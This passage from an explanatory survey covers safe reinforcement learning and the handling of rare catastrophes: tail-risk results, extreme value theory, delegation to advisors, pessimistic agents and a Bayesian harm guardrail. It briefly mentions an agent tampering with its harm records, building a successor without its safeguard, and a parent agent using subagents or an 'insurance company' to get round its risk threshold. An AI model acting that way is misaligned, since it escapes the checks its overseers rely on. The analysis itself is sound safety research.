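In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested this on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They trained it on 100,000 plays of the game and ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. With ordinary rewards, the median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. With the logarithm, the median was 5,645 and the mean was 15,883. When they ran the policy trained on ordinary rewards a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000 because a few of those runs hit jackpots. This policy therefore had the higher average, but 100 runs were far too few to show it.

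If the designer doesn't know how rewards depend on accumulated wealth, the agent can estimate h from data with the formula

$$h(x) = \int_0^x \frac{1}{\sqrt{v(w)}}\,dw$$

where v(w) is the variance of the reward when the accumulated return is w. This stretches the scale where rewards vary little and compresses it where they vary a lot. The method needs a recorded series of returns, and researchers have tried it only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

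The logarithm is much like what Armstrong's critic recommended, since it changes the utility and not the probabilities. It also treats losses very differently from gains, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An agent that maximises expected log wealth therefore refuses any bet that could leave it with nothing, however unlikely that outcome is. So the best argument for discounting rare jackpots does not justify ignoring a small chance of ruin.

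In Baumann and colleagues' other example, which concerns losses, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed. Expected value gives the right answer if the owner calculates it over the robot's whole life. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total, because the calculation then includes the deliveries that a destroyed robot can no longer make, which the single-trip average leaves out.

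The argument from ergodicity also assumes that only one run matters. An owner who pools the winnings of a million agents after two rounds of the coin game will get very close to 110.25 per agent, so the owner should tell them to bet everything. More generally, Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuition against giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one is appealing but untenable in full generality.

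### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst runs

Many methods for training robots safely limit the expected cost of a run, and researchers usually report only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, also measured the worst runs. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per run of up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, each type of violation, such as entering a hazard, adds 1 to the cost of a step. They ran each trained policy 100 times and averaged the costs of the ten worst runs, which gives the CVaR for the worst tenth. They called a policy tail-safe if this average was at most 25.

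The first experiment covered five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, and no algorithm was tail-safe on any task it was tested on. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PointGoal1* | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
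| *PointGoal1* | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| *PointGoal2* | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| *PointButton1* | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |

Most of these policies also broke the limit on average, so the average cost alone would have shown that they were unsafe. Only CPO on *PointGoal1* met the limit on average but broke it in the worst runs. A later experiment on *PointPush1* produced two clearer examples. One algorithm had an average cost of 8 and a worst-tenth cost of 76, and the other had an average cost of 20 and a worst-tenth cost of 204.

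Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on *PointGoal1*. The agent:

- pursued reward only in states from which it predicted that it could stay safe;
- kept track of how much of its cost budget was left;
- faced a penalty that depended on the worst recent runs;
- predicted the whole distribution of future costs and avoided actions with a bad tail.

None of the 17 measured policies was tail-safe. As the penalties increased, the return fell towards zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of outcomes stayed above about 130.

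The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, where a simulated body has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. An algorithm that combines optimistic exploration with a penalty on the predicted tail was tail-safe in every training run on three of the tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. Simpler remedies also worked in some cases. For instance, an ordinary algorithm could meet the worst-tenth limit of 25 when trained with an average limit of 5 or 10.

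Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that an agent can control its worst runs without losing reward only if it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. On the locomotion task *HalfCheetah*, all of the agent's runs stayed within the limit and earned high returns. On *PointGoal2*, the safe runs earned almost nothing. On *PointButton1*, some safe runs earned a lot, but only 7% of runs were safe.

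They present this as a pattern in their data, not a rule. All the successes were in locomotion and all the failures in navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results. In a small test with two hazards, 94% of runs were safe, but the worst tenth still had an average cost of 116, so a high share of safe runs is not enough if the rest are very bad.

The outcomes in the worst tenth of 100 runs are also far more common than the states that designers usually leave out. If one of the policies had a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe on each run, 100 test runs would have a one-in-10,000 chance of including one.

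### Estimating losses beyond the data

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses moderately bad outcomes to estimate how likely much worse ones are. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, set out the usual method, called peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a high threshold u, collects all the losses X above it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses come close to a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

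$$\Pr[X - u > y \mid X > u] \;\approx\; \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ measures the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger ones become rarer. The analyst can then read off the loss that only a fraction α of runs exceed, even if α is too small for the data to contain such a run:

$$u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\Pr[X>u]}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

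Suppose 1% of runs lose more than 10, and a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the excesses over 10 has scale σ = 5 and shape ξ = 0.2. An estimated one run in a million then loses more than about 143, and the average loss in those runs is about 182. If ξ is 0.4 instead, these estimates rise to about 495 and 827. Because ξ is hard to estimate from a small number of excesses, a modest error in it can change the estimates by a factor of several.

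The method also assumes that the losses are independent draws from one distribution, and that the threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold but low enough to leave sufficient data. The average of the worst losses is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the fitting method that Pérez Mendoza and Godin use requires ξ to be below 1/2. Most importantly for safety, the method assumes that the catastrophe is a larger version of the losses in the data. On route B, every run returns 1.01 until the one that returns −C, so there are no moderate losses to extrapolate from and the method gives no warning.

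Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested extreme value theory on a problem that suits it better. Their agent trades a share to offset the losses from a stock option, in a simulated market with occasional price jumps of many sizes. They trained one policy to minimise the average loss in the worst 0.1% of sampled runs, and another to minimise an estimate of the same quantity from extreme value theory. The two policies performed almost identically on 100,000 ordinary test runs. On 3,000 runs in which the option's payoff was among the highest 0.1%, the policy trained with extreme value theory had an average loss of 10.0, compared with 17.5 for the other, and a largest loss of 84, compared with 114. It kept its advantage when they cut the training data from 400,000 runs to 50,000, of which only about 50 belong to the worst 0.1%.

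### Two methods that respond to the tail

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same theory to set a safety margin. Its algorithm, EVO, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the costs above the average and uses a high quantile of the excesses as the margin. The average cost plus this margin has to stay below the limit, so when the tail gets heavier, the margin grows and the agent has to reduce its average cost. EVO also replays rare experiences with very high costs or rewards more often, so that the agent learns more from them.

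They tested EVO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and six training runs per task. They report that it quickly came within the limit and did not exceed it again during training. But the theoretical guarantee covers only the expected cost of each new policy, so single runs can still exceed the limit. EVO also uses the average cost as its threshold, which is low for a theory that holds only in the far tail. The main experiments used samples of 20 costs, supplemented with data from earlier policies. That may be enough to set a useful margin, but not to estimate a one-in-a-million loss.

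In *SteinGate* (2026), Chemingui, Fan and colleagues argue that fitting the tail of the cost distribution during training is fragile, because the distribution changes with every policy update. Their method compares the costs of recent runs with a reference distribution that the designer chooses in advance. The reference specifies how many runs should have zero cost, how many may reach the limit, and how the rest should be distributed between the two. The kernelized Stein discrepancy measures how far the recent runs depart from this reference. If the discrepancy is small enough, the agent learns to increase its reward. Otherwise, it learns only to reduce cost.

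Chemingui and colleagues compared SteinGate with EVO and CPO, again with a limit of 25, ten million steps and six training runs. The table gives the share of runs within the limit during the last fifth of training, and the average return of those runs.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PointGoal1* | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| *PointCircle1* | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
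| *CarGoal1* | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| *CarCircle1* | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and earned more reward on every task. Its results on *PointGoal1* suggest that Tetteh and Fleming's failures there may be avoidable, because it kept nearly all runs within the limit and still earned some reward, though much less than the roughly 25 that unsafe policies earn. SteinGate had ten times as many training steps, which may explain part of the difference.

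Between 0.2% and 1.3% of SteinGate's runs still exceeded the limit, and the table doesn't show by how much. The size of the excess doesn't affect training either, because the method divides each run's cost by the limit and counts anything above 1 as 1. A run with a cost of 26 therefore has the same effect on what the agent learns next as a run with a cost of 26,000.

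## Ruling out unlikely hypotheses about the environment

A catastrophe may look improbable only because the designer doubts the hypothesis under which it would happen, as with the weak bridge on route B. Ignoring the collapse then means ignoring that hypothesis, whose probability can change with every observation.

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before seeing any data. After an observation, the agent multiplies each probability by the chance of that observation if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. These new probabilities are the posterior. For example, an agent might initially assign a probability of one in 1,000 to a bridge being weak. If weak bridges creak on nine crossings in ten and sturdy bridges creak on one in ten, hearing a single creak raises that probability to about nine in 1,000.

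### Traps

A trap is a state that causes a loss the agent can't recover. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only find out by acting, and either first action traps it in one of the two environments. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

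Most guarantees for learning agents assume that the environment has no traps or that it resets after each run. Without such an assumption, thorough exploration is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent that explores enough to eventually become optimal in every computable environment ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, which they define as being unable to destroy itself. The exception is when some course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever.

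An agent could instead refuse any action that is fatal under at least one hypothesis. In Kosoy's example this rules out both actions. With a rich set of hypotheses it rules out every action, including waiting, because some hypothesis always makes the next step fatal. For example, a thousand safe crossings of a bridge don't rule out the hypothesis that it fails on the 1,001st. To act, the agent needs a rule for disregarding hypotheses, and preferably some evidence that doesn't come from trying the dangerous action.

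### Handing uncertain actions to an advisor

In Kosoy's method, the evidence comes from an advisor, who can act in the agent's place. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Every T steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
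2. Before each action, it checks the remaining hypotheses. If there is one on which the advisor would never take this action in this state, the agent lets the advisor choose.
3. It updates the posterior on the new state and on the advisor's choice, if there was one.
4. It deletes every hypothesis with a posterior below η and rescales the rest. If it has deleted the one it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check until the next draw, and delegates when there are none.

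The check works because the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor sometimes takes must be safe. The agent can therefore learn that the bridge is sound by watching the advisor cross it.

Deleting hypotheses lets the agent take what Kosoy calls "calculated risks". Suppose the posterior probability that a bridge is weak has fallen to one in 10,000. Without deletion, the agent would have to delegate at the bridge for as long as that probability stayed above zero, which could be forever. With the threshold η set to one in 1,000, the agent deletes the hypothesis and crosses, with a one in 10,000 chance of losing the robot.

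Each time the agent deletes hypotheses, the chance that the true one is among them is at most η. Starting with N hypotheses, it can do this at most N − 1 times without deleting them all, so the chance of ever deleting the true one is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the prior. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this bound is 0.9%.

A lower η is safer, but the agent needs more help from the advisor. Suppose the advisor takes an optimal action with probability at least b. Each delegation then gives the agent information at least proportional to ηb, and the agent can learn at most ln N in total, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(ηb). With b at 0.1 and the other numbers as before, this bound is about 23,000 times a constant, and dividing η by ten makes it ten times larger.

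Kosoy measures performance by regret, the difference between the expected value of the best policy and that of the agent. The scale runs from 0 to 1 for the agent's whole lifetime, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. Averaged over the hypotheses, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\eta N + \frac{t}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{x}{\eta}} + \left(A+\frac{1}{b}\right)\frac{x}{\eta^2}$$

where x stands for $(1-\gamma)\,T\ln N$, A is the number of actions, and t measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be. The first term covers the risk of deleting the truth, and the second the lasting effects of recoverable mistakes. The third covers reward lost while the agent follows wrong hypotheses, and the last the cost of delegating. Because η appears on top in the first term and underneath in the last two, the best value is neither zero nor large.

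With η and T adjusted to γ, the regret bound shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound falls to a tenth of what it was. The number of delegations grows about tenfold, so their share of all steps falls to a thousandth of what it was. The designer has to fix η in advance for a particular γ.

The scale from 0 to 1 also limits the harm from a trap to the loss of the agent's own future reward. If the harm is instead C, for example because the bridge falls on people, the first term becomes roughly ηNC. With ten hypotheses and a C of a million, keeping this term below 0.01 requires an η of one in a billion. The number of delegations is then a million times higher than before. More severe harm therefore requires a smaller η, just as it requires a lower threshold for rarely reached states.

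The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run value still achievable, and in every state it must take a best action with probability above b. An advisor that meets these conditions can still be quite unskilled. Where no action is fatal, one that picks actions at random meets both, and the agent learns to do much better than the advisor. But a human advisor who makes even one fatal mistake in 10,000 decisions violates the first condition, and the agent would treat the mistake as proof that the action is safe.

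Later methods use familiarity instead of a list of hypotheses. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts on its own if the current state is close to states where it has already had help, and otherwise asks a mentor. Plaut explains that both its regret per step and its rate of asking fall towards zero if it can measure exactly how similar two states are and similar states call for similar behaviour. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain for a reward of 0. It assumes that the reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar, which would be false if a weak bridge looked just like a sound one.

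### Planning for the worst of the probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many models of the environment, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. At each step, their agent ranks the models by posterior and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value:

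$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models the agent has included, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy π if model ν is correct. Suppose four models have posteriors of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and the bridge is weak only in the last. With β at 0.98, the agent plans for the first three and may cross. With β at 0.995, it must also include the fourth, and it avoids the bridge if another option has a better worst case.

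An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it also has a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it samples a model of the environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor acts if this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring falls to zero, though they can't say how quickly.

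The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, no matter how high β is.

The safety guarantee is about unprecedented events. Let E be something that has never happened, such as the release of a certain chemical. Write μ for the true environment and $\mu_E$ for a copy that is identical until E happens and then pays 0 forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so the ratio of their posteriors stays the same. If the copy is among the models the agent plans for, every action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another action or defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's bound amounts to

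$$\Pr[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}] \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior of the copy. If this prior is one in a million and the designer accepts a failure rate of 1%, β has to be within $10^{-8}$ of 1.

The designer doesn't have to define E or know that it is dangerous, because the protection comes from a false model in which E is fatal. However, the agent's set of models must contain both the true environment and this false copy of it. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, so the guarantee covers only events that a program can detect within similar limits. The true rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent never receives the reward of 0 that the false model predicts. The guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes,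 and it ends once E has happened.

The agent avoids beneficial novelties for the same reason it avoids harmful ones. It is also far too slow to run, except with very simple sets of models.

Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent, which treats a reward of −L as possible, needs no cut-off. It averages over all its hypotheses and hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value is −1 or below. If the posterior probability of receiving −L from now on is p, the expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so the agent hands over control whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). If L is a million, that threshold is about two in a million. The designer sets the threshold by choosing the severity L.

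Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent is certain never to cause E before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises E. The agent also performs clearly worse than the best mentor on at most roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first T steps. But nobody can compute the agent's policy exactly, and the agent might build a successor without the safeguard.

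### Taking the highest plausible estimate of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, separate judging risk from choosing actions. An agent proposes an action, and a guardrail blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is above a limit. But the theories behind the estimate may disagree. Bengio and colleagues compare them to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who is right. Using the most pessimistic member's estimate never understates the risk, but in a large committee someone will nearly always object to the proposed action.

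As a compromise, they take the highest estimate among the plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior and count one as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Since the combined posterior can't exceed 1, any theory with a posterior of at least α is plausible.

The guarantee depends on the true theory staying in this group. Let p be its current posterior, P*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and P(z) the average probability of z over all theories. After the agent observes z, the posterior of the true theory is pP*(z)/P(z). The average of its inverse, with z drawn from the true theory, is

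$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{P(z)}{p\,P^*(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}$$

So the inverse never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a one-in-100 chance of reaching 100 times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this using a share whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a one-in-100 chance of growing a hundredfold, an investor could make an expected profit by buying now and selling at that point.

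It follows that, with probability at least 1 − f, the posterior of the true theory never falls below f times its prior. If α is less than f times that prior, the true theory also stays plausible at every step with probability at least 1 − f. As long as it does, the guardrail's estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

Suppose the true theory has a prior of one in 1,000 and the designer accepts a failure rate f of 0.01. The inverse of its posterior starts at 1,000. For the posterior to fall below $10^{-5}$, the inverse has to rise above 100,000, a hundredfold increase that has at most a 1% chance of ever happening during the agent's lifetime. So α must be below $10^{-5}$.

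A 1% failure rate is still high for a catastrophe. If a failure could cause a loss of a million, the designer might want a failure rate f of one in ten million, which requires α below $10^{-10}$. The designer also doesn't know the prior of the true theory. If it is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, a failure rate of 1% requires α below $10^{-8}$. The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions of such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee is supposed to establish. The condition on the prior raises this problem, because checking it would require knowing the true theory.

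The same method offers some protection against tampering. Under one theory, "harm" might mean that harm has occurred, and under another, that the system has recorded harm. The two theories make the same predictions until the recording first fails, so earlier data can't separate them. With a low enough α, both probably stay plausible until then. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

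### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten actions. Each action's average reward depends on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and all 1,024 possible strings are equally likely at first. The game lasts up to 25 steps but ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so pursuing reward conflicts with staying safe. The game also ends if the guardrail blocks every action.

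The experiment ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died. With α in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averages the harm estimates over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

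Each string has a prior of about one in 1,000, as in the worked example, so a failure rate of 1% again requires α below about $10^{-5}$, where the guardrail is overcautious. For α above about one in 1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing. The guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

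The limit on the estimated risk also matters. With a limit of 10% per action, the agent often died even when the guardrail had access to the hidden string, because taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of death.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Computing the posterior is another open problem. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power would bring estimates closer to the true posterior, even without more data.

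A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), returns to averaging. It proposes an AI that predicts the probability of harm but has no goals of its own. The guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm from releasing it are too far above the odds from abstaining. The paper's theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor that systematically understates harm. The theorem measures safety by the posterior rather than the true environment, and it does not establish whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect a given hazard. If the posterior probability that a bridge is weak is one in a million, a perfect predictor will report a risk of about one in a million even when the bridge is in fact weak.

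### What each rule leaves out

| | Delegative learning | Pessimistic agent | Bayesian oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it excludes | Each hypothesis with a posterior below η | The least probable models, with a total weight below 1 − β | Each theory with a posterior below α times the combined weight of itself and the likelier ones |
| What the prior must be like | N equally likely hypotheses, one of them true | Positive weight on the true model and on the copy where E is fatal | More than α/f on the true theory |
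| Limit on the chance of a harmful exclusion | η(N − 1) | (1 − β)/w(μ_E) | f |
| Can an excluded hypothesis return? | No | Yes | Yes |

If delegative learning deletes the true hypothesis, the agent may enter a trap without asking the advisor. Later evidence can't restore the hypothesis, because its probability is now zero. The pessimistic agent and the oracle recalculate their sets at every step, so a model can return to the set if new data support it. For a trap, however, the decisive evidence may not arrive until the catastrophe happens. The oracle is somewhat better protected because it still blocks the action if any other plausible theory gives a high enough estimate of harm.

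The rules also differ when the danger is spread over many hypotheses. Suppose 10,000 hypotheses each have a posterior probability of one in a million, and route B is fatal under all of them, for a different reason under each. Together they make up 1% of the posterior. With η or α at one in 100,000, delegative learning and the oracle exclude all of them. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.999 has to include about 9,000 of them, so it takes route A. A guardrail that averages over the posterior would report a 1% chance of disaster.

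## Small risks that are repeated or divided

A robot that takes route B once will almost certainly be fine, but delivery robots make the same trip over and over. If each run has an independent probability p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n \;\approx\; 1-e^{-np}$$

which is close to np while np is small. The table gives this chance for route B, along with the risk per run that would keep the total at 1%.

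| Runs | Chance of at least one catastrophe on route B | Risk per run that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 1 in a billion |

An evaluator who drops outcomes less likely than one in 100,000 sends the robot along route B every time, because each run presents the same choice. After a million runs, the robot has earned an extra 10,000 and has had one catastrophe on average. If C is a million, the owner is about 990,000 worse off in expectation. The full expectation favours the same route for one run as for a million, because the extra earnings and the expected loss both grow in proportion to the number of runs. But an evaluator who drops the risk counts the expected loss as zero however many times the robot takes it.

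Risks accumulate like this only if each run brings a fresh chance of disaster. If "one in a million" is the designer's credence that a bridge is too weak for any robot, a million crossings together still have a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The total risk is at most np in both cases, so a designer who doesn't know which one applies can use that figure.

The driverless car that ignores risks below 0.0001, from the comment on *Anti-Pascaline agent*, would have its accident after a few years of driving. A fleet could have one much sooner. A thousand cars that each overtake ten times a day make 10,000 manoeuvres, and if each manoeuvre has a risk just under the threshold, the chance of an accident on the first day is about 63%. The commenter suggests a more realistic version in which the car ignores detections that could be pedestrians but are probably false alarms.

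### One hazard described as many

A designer can also push a risk below the threshold without changing the robot, by dividing the risk among many states. Suppose the robot's battery catches fire on one run in 1,000. If the model has a separate state for a fire at each of 1,000 equally likely points along the route, each state has a probability of one in a million. A per-state threshold of one in 100,000 would then exclude the entire fire risk.

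Kosonen calls this the individuation problem. If outcomes are described in enough detail, each one has a negligible probability. One remedy is to treat outcomes as the same unless the agent prefers one to another. The thousand fires then count as one outcome if they all do the same damage, but as separate outcomes if the damage differs by a cent from place to place. In Kosonen's extreme example, a dart hits a board on which every point has a different utility. Each point has a probability of zero of being hit, so any positive threshold excludes every possible result.

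A better fix is to apply the threshold to the probability of entering at least one of the states the designer leaves out, as the ε-cores of Křetínský and Meggendorfer do. Splitting a state into parts doesn't change this probability. An evaluator who looks only at returns can do the same by using the probability of a loss of at least a given size, which counts all the fires together even if their exact costs differ.

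The designer still has to decide whose runs the union covers and over what period. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots that each make 1,000 runs a year. A limit of 1% per robot per year allows a risk of one in 100,000 per run, and the fleet could then have about ten catastrophes a year. A limit of 1% for the whole fleet over ten years allows only one in a billion per run, which is 10,000 times stricter. If the company never intends to stop, any fixed positive risk per run will eventually add up to more than the limit. Budgets that shrink at each step solve this, but they eventually allow the agent almost no risk.

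Kosonen gives two cases in which a large probability is divided into small ones across people. In the first, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Each person enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so the shot seems good for everyone, although the bullet will very probably hit somebody. In the second, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, even though together they would almost certainly have stopped it.

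The operators could avoid this by asking whether the group has a non-negligible chance of success. But then what each operator should do depends on how many others there are, even if they are far away and beyond that operator's influence. Whether a company's robot may take route B could depend on how many robots a competitor owns. Using expected loss avoids this problem because each run adds pC to the total, however the designer groups the runs.

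### A threshold for the whole plan or for each step

Armstrong's agent applies its threshold ε once, to a plan for its whole future. Most practical agents decide one step at a time. *Anti-Pascaline agent* examines what happens when a whole-plan agent, the parent, builds a short-sighted subagent that applies a threshold to each decision separately. The parent can choose only the subagent's threshold.

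The subagent is then offered coupons. Each coupon pays 1 with some probability and costs ε², which is so small that it only breaks ties. The table shows four possible worlds.

| World | What the subagent can buy | Chance of a prize if it buys everything | What the parent wants | Threshold the subagent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | One coupon with chance 0.75ε | 0.75ε | Don't buy | ε works |
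| W2 | One coupon with chance 1.5ε | 1.5ε | Buy | ε works |
| W3 | Two coupons with chance 0.75ε each | About 1.5ε | Buy both | Below 0.75ε |
| W4 | Half the time, one coupon with chance 1.5ε | 0.75ε | Don't buy | Above 1.5ε |

In W3, a subagent with the parent's threshold sees two separate chances of 0.75ε and ignores both. The parent sees a combined chance of about 1.5ε, so it has to lower the subagent's threshold. In W4, the subagent sees a chance of 1.5ε when the offer arrives, and buys. Beforehand, the parent sees only a 50% chance of the offer, and so a 0.75ε chance of a prize. It has to raise the subagent's threshold in this case, so no single adjustment works in every world.

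In two further cases, the subagent is offered one of two coupons with equal probability. The first has a 0.75ε chance of winning, and the second pays 2 if it wins. If the second has a 1.5ε chance of winning (W6), buying whichever coupon is offered gives a total chance of 1.125ε, and the parent wants the subagent to do so. If the second has only a 1.05ε chance (W7), the total is 0.9ε, and the parent wants it to buy neither. Whether the subagent should buy the first coupon therefore depends on the second coupon's chance of winning, even when the second isn't offered.

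The same arithmetic applies to losses. The driverless car repeats the mistake in W3 on a large scale. A whole-plan threshold fixes this, because a plan with 10,000 dangerous manoeuvres has a high total risk. However, a whole-plan agent can still accept risks that add up to just under ε, and W4 shows how it can be less careful than a step-by-step agent. Suppose ε is one in 10,000, the robot has a one-in-1,000 chance of ever meeting a flooded road, and driving through the flood leads to catastrophe 5% of the time. The plan "drive through floods" has a total risk of one in 20,000, so the agent ignores the risk and adopts the plan to save a minute. If the robot does meet a flood, it drives through despite the 5% chance of catastrophe, while a step-by-step agent with the same ε would stop.

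Another commenter suggests that the agent could get around its probability threshold by creating an "insurance company" that would buy improbable rewards from the subagents at roughly their fair price. Each subagent would then receive a guaranteed payment instead of a tiny chance of a reward, so it would have no small probability to ignore. The company would pool small chances, as the parent does in W3.

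### The case for and against neglect

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent may ignore a probability just because it is small. Kosonen reports that Monton thinks people ought to, while N. J. J. Smith thinks they may but don't have to. Monton's threshold is one in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row, though Monton allows people to choose different thresholds within reason. Smith is partly concerned with infinite gambles that have no well-defined expected value. Ignoring their rarest outcomes can give them one. If a gamble has finitely many outcomes, Smith's threshold can be lower than the probability of each, so none has to be ignored. An MDP with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many possible runs, so this argument gives its designer no reason to ignore a rare crash.

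Yoaav Isaacs objects that probabilities can't be rationally neglected. As Kaczmarek summarises the objection in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, people who ignore small probabilities will pass up long shots worth taking and accept arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. A million runs on route B would then count as one choice with a 63% chance of disaster. But the agent still has to decide which choices are similar enough to group, and this is the boundary problem again.

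Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, takes the idea of grouping choices further. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time if they thought of each choice as part of a long series. If the series should guide each choice, an agent should therefore maximise expected value even in a single case. This supports counting the catastrophe on route B, which has a real chance of happening over a long series of choices.

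The argument is weaker when the event almost certainly won't occur even in a long series. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a gamble that, if it fails, puts everyone on Earth through fifty years of agony. Pascal can accept it about 20 million times, but the chance of ever winning is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros). The prize is so large that accepting maximizes expected value, yet refusing will almost certainly turn out better in the long run.

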